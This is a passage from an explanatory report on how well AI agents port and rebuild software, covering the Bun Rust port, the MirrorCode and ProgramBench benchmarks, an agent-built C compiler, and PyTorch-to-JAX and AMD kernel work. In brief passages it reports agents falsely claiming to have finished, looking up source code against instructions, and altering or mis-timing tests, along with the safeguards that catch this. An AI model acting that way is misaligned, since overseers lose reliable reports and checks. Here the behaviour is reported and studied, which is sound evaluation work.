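Agents reviewed every line and Sumner read a good deal of the code himself, so "unreviewed" is too strong, although no person read all of it. Testing a port is also easier than Kelley implies, because a port is supposed to change behaviour as little as possible, and a test suite that misses old bugs can still be good at detecting changes. Bun's tests detected them well enough to produce a working program, but the 19 regressions show that Kelley is right that the tests could not catch everything.

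Kelley also disputes the benefits of switching to Rust. Sumner reports that the new version is 2% to 5% faster and credits a technique that optimises the whole program as its parts are joined. Kelley replies that Zig already supported this technique, and that much of the reduction in Bun's file size came from engineering unrelated to Rust. They also disagree about how well the team had tested the original version. Sumner says the team was fuzzing Bun (feeding it random inputs to provoke crashes) around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him it was not fuzzing at all. Both could be right if the fuzzing started after those conversations.

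AkitaOnRails, a blogger who supports the port, replied with *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which put the technical dispute to two AI models, including Claude Fable 5 itself. The post defends Rust by arguing that the compiler reports many memory errors before the program runs, while Zig's tools find them only when a test reaches the faulty code. It accepts, however, that the gains in speed and size have mixed causes, that restructuring the Zig code might have achieved some of the same reliability, and that nobody knows which approach would have been cheaper.

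These arguments matter more for choosing a programming language than as evidence about AI, because agents could have ported the code competently even if porting it was a mistake.

### The port in production

Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code on 17 June. In *3 posts tagged “jarred-sumner”*, Willison (2026) describes checking this on his own computer and finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

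Prisma, a company that hosts software for developers, also adopted the port before its official release. The version of Bun it had been using leaked memory and could not recover its database connections after a pause, and the Rust version handled both problems. Prisma claimed only that the port worked better than the old version in Prisma's own conditions. It said the unsafe code still needed auditing and people still needed to review the translation.

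The stable release took much longer than the port. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The team's work in that time included 11 rounds of AI security review. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his work to Bun, complains of repeated broken promises about the date. He also points to more than 5,000 proposed changes awaiting a decision, and to a month in which one bot made 15,800 commits (recorded changes) while Sumner made 790. The release also contained many new features, so the port cannot account for the whole delay. Even so, the 11 days measure only the time to a version that passed its tests.

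For the same reason, Bun's improvements since then are poor evidence about the port. *Bun 1.4*, the release announcement by jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026), reports that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. The team achieved this mainly by changing how Bun manages memory and schedules its clean-up, and might have made similar changes in Zig. The drop in memory use for repeated builds is more closely linked to the port. Building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB in the last Zig version and 609 MB in the new one. Sumner says the team had tried to fix that memory leak in Zig but wasn't confident enough to merge the fix, because Zig has no equivalent of Rust's automatic clean-up.

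A later release, Bun 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues but introduced an error that stopped some programs from loading. Bun 1.4.2 corrected that error, along with a rare crash in the part that runs JavaScript and another during memory clean-up. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 fixes in October. These totals do not separate porting mistakes from older bugs and faults in new features, so they do not show how many errors the agents left in the code.

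Outside companies have continued to adopt Bun since the port. In *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, Allam (2026) announced on 30 October that Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, had moved its Bun service to version 1.4.4. The service used to run customers' code on Bun and its own code on Node.js, a rival, but now runs both on Bun. Months of use by paying customers are better evidence that the port works than the tests it passed in May, because those customers run code that the agents never saw.

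### A port without an inherited test suite

Anthropic's guide also describes a port by Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group. Over a weekend, agents converted one of the group's internal tools from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Before the port, preparing a release for all platforms took about half an hour, including about eight minutes to compile for each one. Each compilation now takes about two seconds.

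Krieger redesigned the program, so his rulebook was a design document and the agents could not just compare files line by line. They also had to supply information that the original left out. A Python function can accept any object with the right features, but TypeScript programmers normally write down what each function accepts and returns. Krieger ran the entire migration three times, revising the rules and discarding the output after each of the first two runs.

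Krieger had no test suite to carry over, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios in both programs and compared the results. He treated every difference as a bug, and a separate agent worked on each failing scenario until all seven passed. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it for four nights in a row, fixing what broke. These tests found small faults the scenarios had missed.

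The Krieger port shows that agents can build much of an oracle themselves if the original program still runs. It is weaker evidence than the Bun port that the new code is correct. Its seven scenarios cover far less than Bun's 60,000 tests, and a model that gets a feature wrong may repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests. The tool's users work at Anthropic, which has not published a count of later regressions. This approach is also limited in research engineering, because an engineer who builds a new training method has no older program that gives the right answers.

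## How large a program can agents rebuild without its source?

The agents that ported Bun and those that ported Krieger's tool could read the original code. In MirrorCode, the benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents can run the original program but can't read its source code. They therefore can't translate it file by file, and have to work out what the program does and design the whole replacement.

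Two tests of this kind gave very different results in 2026. When MirrorCode was released in June, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%. Seven weeks earlier, the same model had solved none of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a similar benchmark from Meta.

### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode has 25 target programs, all run from the command line. They include Unix utilities, bioinformatics software, interpreters, code analysers, and tools for cryptography and compression. Epoch AI gives the agent the program's documentation and a set of visible example tests, and lets it run the original program on any input. The agent can also score its own code against those tests any number of times. It has no internet access.

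Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and on average 34% of them are hidden from the agent. To solve a task, the new program must print exactly what the original prints in every test, hidden or visible, including error messages. So the agent must copy the original's bugs and rounding quirks as well as its intended behaviour.

An agent could try to cheat by having its program call the original or by tampering with the scoring. Epoch AI prevents both by scoring the agent's code outside the environment where the agent works, in one that does not contain the original. An agent that only stores the right answer to each visible test fails the hidden tests. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat by any means they could find, none succeeded.

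Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives agents unusually large budgets. It reports that many coding benchmarks limit spending to $1–$10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. One attempt to rebuild one of the largest MirrorCode programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

### What agents have rebuilt

The best-documented case is gotree, a toolkit for the branching diagrams that biologists use to show how species are related. It has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on a rarely used command for editing dates. Under the benchmark's rule, they did not solve the task, though anyone who needed the program would probably accept these versions.

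Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. This is a judgment, and Epoch cites no timed attempt to support it, as METR does for its time horizons. At 40 hours a week, the estimate is 80 to 680 hours, or between 7 and 57 times the 12-hour time horizon of early 2026. The top of the range is 8.5 times the bottom, a difference of about three doublings. Time horizons doubled roughly ten times between 2022 and early 2026, so the uncertainty about this task equals about a year of progress.

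It is also unclear how often a person would succeed. One engineer who attempted some of the MirrorCode tasks by hand doesn't recall ever matching a program completely. A person could need much less time to make a near-perfect copy than a perfect one, since the last few mismatches may be the hardest to find.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the other leading scores at release as 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

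For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one attempt by a model produced a perfect copy, according to the MirrorCode paper (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 466*). For four more, the best attempt scored above 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

The size of the largest program agents have rebuilt depends on what counts as success. The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the "large" group. But according to the paper, as Clark quotes it, Opus 4.7 reimplemented pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. Both could be right if the copy of pkl, like that of gotree, was nearly perfect but didn't count as solved.

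Line counts are a rough guide. Another target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders the columns of a table but is listed at 87,000 lines, presumably the count for the whole toolkit it belongs to. On this evidence, agents in mid-2026 could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly, and perhaps one several times larger.

These scores predate Claude Fable 5, the model behind much of the Bun port. Newer scores on Epoch AI's leaderboard could differ from the paper's only because the test conditions are different. The leaderboard leaves out the ten small programs and has agents write the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada, which has far less public code to learn from. The paper covered all 25 programs, with up to six languages, and most attempts had a tenth of the current token budget.

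### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks based on open-source programs, ranging from small text tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. As in MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program but not read its source, and has documentation but no internet access. The main difference is that the agent sees none of the tests.

A separate agent wrote those tests. It ran the original on many inputs, recorded the results, and kept adding tests to reach parts of the code that earlier tests had missed. Another program flagged tests that were too easy to pass, such as those that checked only whether the program finished without an error. The typical task had 770 tests.

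Yang and colleagues tried nine models, and none passed every test for any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

On 12 May, six days after the date on the paper, one of its lead authors reported the first solved task in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026). GPT-5.5 had solved the same task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. Mercor's *ProgramBench* leaderboard, which uses 100 tasks, shows a top score of 4.3%. One attempt per task, marked solved or unsolved, would give a whole-number percentage, so the score must be an average over several attempts or some other measure. Either way, it is far below the scores on MirrorCode.

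### Why the same model scored 56% and zero

Program size does not explain the gap. The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and agents failed to match even the small ones.

The visible tests probably explain much of it. Suppose an agent's program passes each test with probability q, and the tests are independent. Its chance of passing all n tests is qⁿ. With q at 99% and 770 hidden tests, that is about 0.04%. If the agent can see 66% of the tests and fix every failure among them, only 262 tests can still fail, and the chance rises to about 7%. With q at 99.9%, seeing and fixing the same share raises the chance from 46% to 77%. Real tests are not independent, and fixing a visible failure often fixes hidden ones too, which would help the MirrorCode agent further.

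Tests also give an agent a reason to keep working. In ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 made an average of 93 calls per task and spent $3.81, against $251 for gotree. Each attempt could last six hours, but in 98.1% of all runs the agent submitted its work before reaching any limit. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the limits did not constrain the models. That is fair, but an agent that never sees a test fail can easily believe it has finished. GPT 5.4 made only 16 calls per task, wrote almost all its code in one go, and in 39.5% of its runs never changed a file after creating it.

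ProgramBench also ran its models at their makers' default settings. GPT-5.5's first success came at higher settings, which suggests that more effort helps, although it was also newer than any model in the paper.

Some ProgramBench tasks may be unfair. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 and found no test that used a command missing from the program's documentation. Critics have since pointed out that the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, use two commands missing from the documentation given to the agent. An agent could hardly guess that such commands exist, and one such omission is enough to fail the task, because every test must pass. MirrorCode has fewer programs, and its developers spent much of their time removing unfair ones. Still, a few impossible tests cannot be the main reason for the low scores on ProgramBench. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests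 on only six of the 200 programs, and a few impossible tests would rarely keep it below that threshold.

Rerunning MirrorCode without the visible tests would show how much those tests matter. If they matter as much as these figures suggest, MirrorCode is a good guide to migrations like Bun's. An agent porting research code without tests is more like an agent in ProgramBench, which must decide for itself what to check and when to stop.

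### A C compiler from 16 agents

A project at Anthropic in early 2026 was larger than gotree and had looser requirements. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust without internet access. The programs it compiled had to work, but the machine code did not have to match the output of GCC, the standard open-source compiler.

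The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, using just under $20,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's prices. It can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and started again. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It failed on the Linux kernel, which is a single huge task, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

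Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle.

1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault lies outside the files that the agents' compiler handled.
3. If it fails, the script hands some of those files back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the fault.

The agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Once every file compiled correctly by itself, they still had to look for pairs of files that failed only in combination.

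This method needs a working compiler for the same language, so agents writing the first compiler for a new language would have to find their bugs some other way. Carlini's agents wrote the code without supervision, but in a setup that he, an expert, kept improving. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback the agents received. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to prevent this.

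The compiler has serious gaps. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that stage. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the repairs often broke something else, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. The model had improved quickly, though. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

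A benchmark that checks only output would miss the inefficiency. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass all their tests and still run orders of magnitude slower than the original.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the agents' code and was generally impressed. One of his points that Willison (2026) highlights in *The Claude C Compiler* is that rewriting and translating code is becoming a job for AI, while design and stewardship matter more. ProgramBench offers some evidence that agents are weak at design. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had three files where the original had 15, and the models wrote fewer and longer functions. The solutions were also less than half as long as the originals, though this may be partly because they left out features.

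### Could the models have remembered the programs?

Models have probably read the source code of the MirrorCode programs during training, because the programs are open-source, and cutting off internet access does not remove what a model has already learned. Rebuilding gotree is much easier for a model that has learned how it works inside than for one that has to discover it. The same doubt applies to the C compiler, since GCC's source is public and so are many textbooks on writing C compilers.

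Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, so memorisation was not enough for success and, as far as the screen could detect, not necessary. But a model that cannot reproduce a program's code may still have memorised how the program is organised or how it handles unusual inputs. Epoch AI does not rule out that memorisation contributed to the scores, though it expects the ability to carry over to code the models were not trained on.

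It also keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on those tasks. But if those programs are open-source like the others, their code could still have been in a model's training data.

Another way to look for copying is to forbid models from using each program's original language, as Yang and colleagues did. Scores for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fell noticeably, those for the three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. If all the models had been reproducing source code from memory, all of them should have done worse. But the result is hard to interpret because the rule also pushed models towards Python, which some of them may handle better. The test can also detect only fairly literal copying, since a remembered design is useful in any language.

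Agents with internet access can look up a program's source code, which is easier than rebuilding the program from its behaviour. When Yang and colleagues gave models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models tested, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so it is uncertain how often the agents cheated. A claim that an agent with web access rebuilt a public program from its behaviour alone deserves little trust unless someone has checked the record of what the agent did.

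Contamination works differently in an ordinary port, where the agent already has the source. Remembering the source adds little, but having seen a finished version in the new language or framework would help. Much of the code inside an AI company has never been public in any form. A forecaster interested in that code would learn more from a rebuild of an unpublished program, scored by MirrorCode's rules, than from another success on a public one.

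## Can agents move AI code to another framework or chip?

Porting machine-learning code is closer to research engineering than porting a program like Bun is, because the agent has to train models and get them working on particular chips. The best agent tested so far can port most small research projects. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents 20 projects written in PyTorch for GPUs to rebuild in JAX on TPUs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15, and no other agent succeeded on more than nine.

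According to figures that Cai and colleagues cite, TPUs provided about 18% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 4% of the framework-based code released with machine-learning papers in 2024 used JAX. Researchers with TPUs therefore have to port most published code before they can run it, unless software such as TorchTPU can run it unchanged.

### What changes between PyTorch and JAX

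Like Keras, PyTorch stores a model's weights and other changing values inside the model and updates them there. JAX does not, so an agent porting a PyTorch program to JAX has to find every value that PyTorch updates implicitly and pass it into and out of functions explicitly.

Mistakes in porting random-number code are easy to miss. Many models use dropout, which switches off a random selection of signals at each training step. PyTorch draws the selection from a shared random-number generator that advances automatically, whereas a JAX programmer has to supply a new "key" each time. If the port reuses the same key at every step, it switches off the same signals throughout training without raising an error.

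The two frameworks also run code differently. PyTorch usually carries out one operation at a time, while JAX programs usually go through a compiler called XLA. The first time JAX compiles a function, it runs the Python code with placeholders instead of numbers, records the operations, and turns the record into a program for the chip. Later calls use that program and skip the Python, so an ordinary Python line that counts training steps runs once and the count stays at one. An instruction such as "stop if the loss is below 2" causes an error because the loss has no value yet during recording. JAX also has to compile again for every new input size, so even a correct port can waste much of its time compiling.

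Some settings have the same name but different meanings. Batch normalisation keeps running averages for use after training, and both PyTorch and Flax update them using a setting called momentum, written here as m:

- PyTorch: new average = (1 − m) × old average + m × latest batch
- Flax: new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × latest batch

The default momentum for batch normalization is 0.1 in PyTorch and 0.99 in Flax. PyTorch's default gives the latest batch 10% of the weight in the running average, and a port to Flax must set momentum to 0.9 to match it. If the port keeps Flax's default, the latest batch counts for 1%, and if it copies 0.1 from the original, the latest batch counts for 90%.

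When JAX multiplies matrices of 32-bit numbers on a TPU, it normally rounds them to a 16-bit format first, which can change each number by up to about 0.4%. Someone has to decide how far the ported program's results may differ from the original's. A TPU machine may also consist of several computers. One used in XStack has eight, with four chips each, and the ported program has to start on all eight at once.

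### Google's conversion of YouTube models

In March 2026, Nikolov and colleagues described the agents that convert Google's old TensorFlow models to JAX. In early trials, the agents called functions that did not exist and wrote code that often would not build. On large models, a single agent also lost track of the job or reported that it had finished when it hadn't, so the team divided the work.

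1. A conventional program traces all the code that a model depends on. From this, a planner agent writes a list of steps, starting with the parts that don't depend on any unconverted code. Each step adds a few hundred lines at most and includes a condition for deciding when it is complete.
2. An orchestrator agent groups the steps into manageable chunks, selects the instructions for each chunk, and decides whether to retry, skip or stop after a failure.
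3. A coder agent writes the code for one chunk, builds it, tests it and fixes what fails. When the coder declares that it has finished, the system asks it to check its work against the assignment.
4. The coder writes a summary of its changes for the agents that work on later chunks.

The coder follows written instructions called playbooks. Some cover Google's tools and coding style. Another, which Gemini wrote from the official documentation, lists pitfalls such as differing defaults. The most specific covers YouTube's conventions, and Gemini wrote it under an engineer's supervision, using two YouTube models that engineers had converted by hand.

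Nikolov and colleagues tested the system on six other YouTube models of about 900 to 16,000 lines each, including dependencies. For each model, they wrote a checklist of features the JAX version should have. A separate agent then inspected the port without seeing the original. On average, the full system satisfied 78% of the checklist, compared with 40% for a single agent with no planner and only general instructions. The single agent usually got the model's structure right but left out loss functions, metrics and other logic. Giving it the playbooks did not help, apparently because 3,000 lines of extra instructions were too much for it to handle.

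The full system's scores fell to 65% and 59% on the two largest models. The checklist mainly measures whether a port's parts are present, so even a high score would not prove that the port was correct.

Google also checks the migrated code's numerical outputs. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) explains that the system uses gradient ascent to search for the input on which the old and new versions of a layer disagree most.

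1. Give both layers the same weights and the same input.
2. Measure the difference between their outputs.
3. Calculate how that difference would change with each number in the input, and adjust the input to make the difference larger.
4. Repeat until the difference stops growing.

If f is the old layer, g the new one and η the size of each adjustment, step 3 replaces the input x with

x + η ∇ₓ ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

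This should catch errors that ordinary inputs hide. For example, if a normalisation layer has the wrong ε, the search would move towards inputs with very little variance, where the error shows.

Rogers and Ranganathan describe this as mathematically verifying that the layers are equivalent, but that overstates the result, because gradient ascent can stop at a small difference and miss a larger one elsewhere. The test also compares one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that the whole model will train the same way. Nikolov and colleagues considered comparing complete models automatically, but found that setting up such a test could be as hard as the migration.

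#### How much time it saved

Google's headline speed-up of 6.4 to 8 times comes from two production models that engineers had already converted by hand. Nikolov and colleagues compared the time this had taken with the time an expert needed to review and fix the system's version until it was equally good and ready for training. The system cut the time from about 16 hours to 2 for the smaller model and from about 32 hours to 5 for the larger one. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because there was little manual work to save and they still had to read the generated code.

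Two models are a very small sample. Nikolov and colleagues do not say whether they are the same two from which Gemini wrote the YouTube playbook. If they are, the system had an unfair advantage. On the other hand, the system wrote unit tests for its ports and the engineers had not written any for theirs, so the comparison leaves out some of the system's work.

The hours in this comparison probably cover only part of a migration. Rogers and Ranganathan write that the system reduced several months of engineering to a few weeks, followed by expert review. Google's estimate of hundreds of engineering years for thousands of models also implies that each migration takes longer than the hours compared here. For example, 300 years across 3,000 models would be 200 hours each. If 32 of those hours were for conversion and the system cut them to 5, the total would fall by only about 14%.

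Experts still supervised the playbooks, wrote the checklists, and reviewed and repaired every port. They also debugged models that trained unstably or ran too slowly after the port. Nikolov and colleagues hope to build agents for this debugging. It is more like research engineering than translating the code is. Many of the converted models had not reached production at the time of writing, so subtle errors may have gone unnoticed.

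### Changing the framework but not the chip

T2J-Bench, a benchmark from researchers at Google and several universities, tests whether a port from PyTorch to JAX behaves like the original on the same kind of GPU. Its first version, from May 2026, had 45 conversions, each requiring about 4.4 hours of expert work. The best agent passed 28.9% of them on the first attempt.

*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 63 tasks. In 45 of these, the agent ports a program that further trains a language or vision model using one of three methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers; or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In the other 18 tasks, the agent ports software that runs a finished model for users. The agent gets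 the original code, the published weights, one GPU and three hours. It must also write a program that converts the weights without using PyTorch.

An evaluator then checks the port in three stages.

1. The structure: whether the port has the right parts and interfaces and works on a machine without PyTorch. An agent can't pass by secretly calling the original framework.
2. The numbers: whether the port gives the same outputs, losses and gradients as the original when both have the same weights and inputs.
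3. The behaviour: whether complete training runs follow the same course and produce equally good models, or whether the serving software handles users' requests in the same way. A run that takes more than about twice as long as the original scores zero.

If S, N and B are the scores for structure, numbers and behaviour, each between 0 and 1, the total is

R = S × (N + B) / 2

A port that fails every structural check therefore scores zero, even if its numbers are good. Since R gives partial credit, the new scores are not comparable with the earlier pass rate.

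The benchmark's reference ports score 0.980, while the best off-the-shelf agent, Claude Opus 5 in the OpenCode scaffold, averaged 0.676. It scored 0.927 for structure but only 0.670 for numbers and 0.741 for behaviour, so many of its ports looked complete without closely matching the originals. It also did much worse on PPO (0.597) than on supervised fine-tuning (0.807). In PPO, the model learns from answers it has just generated, so a small error can affect the data for the next step.

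The scaffold made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.087 in Google's own command-line tool and 0.361 in OpenCode. Feng and colleagues built a scaffold that repeatedly runs the original and the port side by side, looks for differences and sends the agent back to fix them. This raised Opus 5's score from 0.649 in Claude Code to 0.723. When the OpenCode agent spent more time on its finished ports without this feedback, its average score fell from 0.676 to 0.628, and 22 of the 63 ports got worse.

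An earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues had better results. They had GPT-5.5 convert 12 small PyTorch projects to JAX, also on a GPU, and the converted code passed 116 of 117 checks. The checks were strict and included matching outputs, gradients and generated text. But the 12 projects included several teaching examples, while T2J-Bench includes reinforcement learning and serving software. Translation between the frameworks looks nearly solved for small projects, but it is still unreliable for the larger systems that AI companies use.

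### Changing both the framework and the chip

Research code rarely comes with tests, but a research project usually reports a result, such as the accuracy of a trained model. XStack (Cai et al., November 2026) therefore counts a port as correct if it reproduces that result. A port of nanoGPT, which trains a small language model, has to reach a loss of 3.12 or lower on unseen text. A port of airbench, which trains an image classifier, has to average at least 93.93% accuracy over 25 runs.

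Cai and colleagues considered more than 200 projects and rejected most because their published numbers were not trustworthy. One they kept, makemore, has a published loss of about 1.92, but the original code averaged 1.989 over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The original code would have failed a test with the published number as its target, so Cai and colleagues set the limit at 2.023, two standard deviations above the average.

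Each port goes through the following process.

1. The agent receives the PyTorch project and a TPU machine with no machine-learning software. It has to install everything, fetch the data, write the JAX version and get it working at full scale. It has no fixed deadline, but it doesn't know which result the evaluators will check or what number it has to reach.
2. The evaluators copy the port to a freshly wiped machine and run the full training once. For most projects this should take between 12 minutes and 6 hours.
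3. A script compares the result with the target. If the port reaches it, two AI judges check that the number comes from the right experiment and that the agent didn't cheat.
4. If the port fails, the agent gets a second chance. It now receives instructions for the main experiment, though still not the target, and may change only the script that launches the training.
5. The trained weights must load into the original PyTorch model.

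The second phase exists because many projects contain several experiments, and an agent may port the code correctly but run a different experiment from the one the evaluators intended. The phase does little to help an agent whose port is faulty, since the rest of the code is frozen.

| Agent | Projects passed in phase 1 (of 20) | Passed after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 15 (75%) |
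| GPT-5.6-sol | 6 | 9 (45%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 | 8 (40%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 5 (25%) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3 | 4 (20%) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 2 (10%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 | 1 (5%) |

Opus 5 came closer to a perfect score than the table suggests. It reached the target number on 19 of the 20 projects, but the judges rejected three of those results, and in another the weights would not load because they had the wrong names. Before submitting, it ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one, which other agents often failed to do.

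Both judges were GPT-5.6-sol, one of the models being tested. This doesn't seem to have helped it, since the judges rejected six of the 15 results in which it reached the target. Cai and colleagues also checked many of the rejections by hand and agreed with them.

The exact percentages are uncertain because each agent attempted each project only once. For 15 successes in 20 projects, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. On ten projects, only one of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded, and in eight of those it was Opus 5. Opus 5 is therefore probably better at this kind of work.

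Each of the 20 projects was passed by at least one agent, except nanoVLM, which trains a model to answer questions about images. Opus 5 failed on four projects that weaker agents passed, including one that only DeepSeek's cheap model passed. Current agents can therefore do nearly all of these ports between them, but no single agent can be relied on to do any particular one.

Cai and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on the change of chip, because GPT-5.5 had passed almost every check when the port stayed on a GPU. Their own results only weakly support this. Of the five projects that appear in both experiments, GPT-5.5 passed every check on four on a GPU, while GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5 each passed four on TPUs. The newer models may have made up for the added difficulty of changing chips, but a lot of the gap between the two experiments probably comes from XStack's harder projects and the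 weaker agents in its average.

XStack does not show how long the same work would take a person, because nobody timed an engineer on it. It also does not test whether a port is efficient, since a run fails for slowness only if it takes more than ten times as long as expected. A port several times slower than the original could therefore pass, but a company that spends heavily on training models could not accept it.

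The results also leave out the strongest models available at the end of 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Cai and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5, which did much of the Bun port, or any Google model, although Google developed both JAX and TPUs. The best current agent would probably pass more than 75%.

### Running Claude on AMD chips

At an AMD event in July 2026, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, described using Claude to get the company's software working on AMD hardware. Anthropic was considering AMD's GPUs, and AMD had provided a rack of MI355s to test. According to a transcript of the event, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Brown said that Anthropic expected this to be a big job, but that one engineer connected the rack to Claude, told it to bring up the machine and left it running over the weekend. Claude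 produced a graph showing the performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack "going up and up and up". Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined AMD's offer of engineering help.

*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives another account, in which Brown did the work himself using a command called "/goal". It also specifies that Claude was porting Anthropic's inference software, which runs finished models. Porting training software would have been a different and probably harder test.

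Brown gave no figures for the speed the model reached or how it compared with Nvidia's chips, so the rising graph could have started from a very low point. Brown also didn't say how Anthropic checked the model's answers. Anthropic already used several kinds of chip, so its engineers had probably organised the code to make adding another easier. Both companies also benefit from the story, since Anthropic sells Claude and AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

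Anthropic did, however, agree to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips, which it would hardly have done if its software had run badly on them. The deal is for a newer chip, the MI455X, which needs more porting. According to Shan and colleagues, it has a completely different instruction set from the MI355's and needs its own kernels. It also runs threads in groups of 32, whereas AMD wrote its older kernels for groups of 64. AMD (2026) announced that the companies would work together for several years, using Claude to optimise programs for AMD's GPUs and speed up development of ROCm, its GPU software. The weekend's work seems to have shown that the port was feasible but that much of the optimisation was still to do.

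### Agent-written chip code

Some agent-written code for chips is already in public use. Shan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, use agents to get AI models running on several kinds of chip on the day the models are released. An agent fetches the instructions for a model, sets it up and runs performance tests on the actual machine. If something fails, the agent traces the fault and writes a fix, with some guidance from an engineer. The team has contributed several of these fixes to open-source software for serving models. One repaired a kernel for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and another made a technique for generating text faster work with MiniMax M3 on AMD chips. They say a team their size, about two and a half engineers, could not have worked this quickly three to six months earlier.

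AMD has built agents to make existing code faster. Its system measures a complete program to find the kernels that take the most time, and an agent called GEAK writes alternatives. The system then runs the whole program with each version and keeps a new kernel only if the program gets faster. On the MI355X, one rewrite made a complete program about 21.8% faster. Another type of kernel stalled at about 1.1 times its original speed.

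AMD's developers found that they could not trust the measured speeds, because GEAK at first sometimes timed the original kernel instead of the new one. They also added a mode that discards any changes the agent makes to the test files, since such changes could make a wrong kernel appear correct. Shan and colleagues conclude that writing a kernel is now easier than trusting the result.

In controlled tests, agents write correct kernels more easily than fast ones. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents half an hour to write a kernel for each of 210 operations on an Nvidia GPU. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 87% right, but those kernels averaged 78% of the speed of the existing code. When compared with Nvidia's highly tuned library for matrix calculations, it got 94% right, but those kernels ran at about half the library's speed.

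Agents that did well on Nvidia's chips did not always do well on others. AutoKernel, an agent designed to write kernels, wrote correct ones for 87% of 110 common operations on Nvidia hardware but only 25% on a Chinese chip, Iluvatar's CoreX. Zang and colleagues had all the agents use Triton, a language that works on several makers' chips, so the agents did not have to learn a new language for each chip. Part of the drop may come from Iluvatar's less mature software, since a correct kernel can fail if the compiler has a bug. The models in this study date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

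### The debate over Nvidia's software advantage

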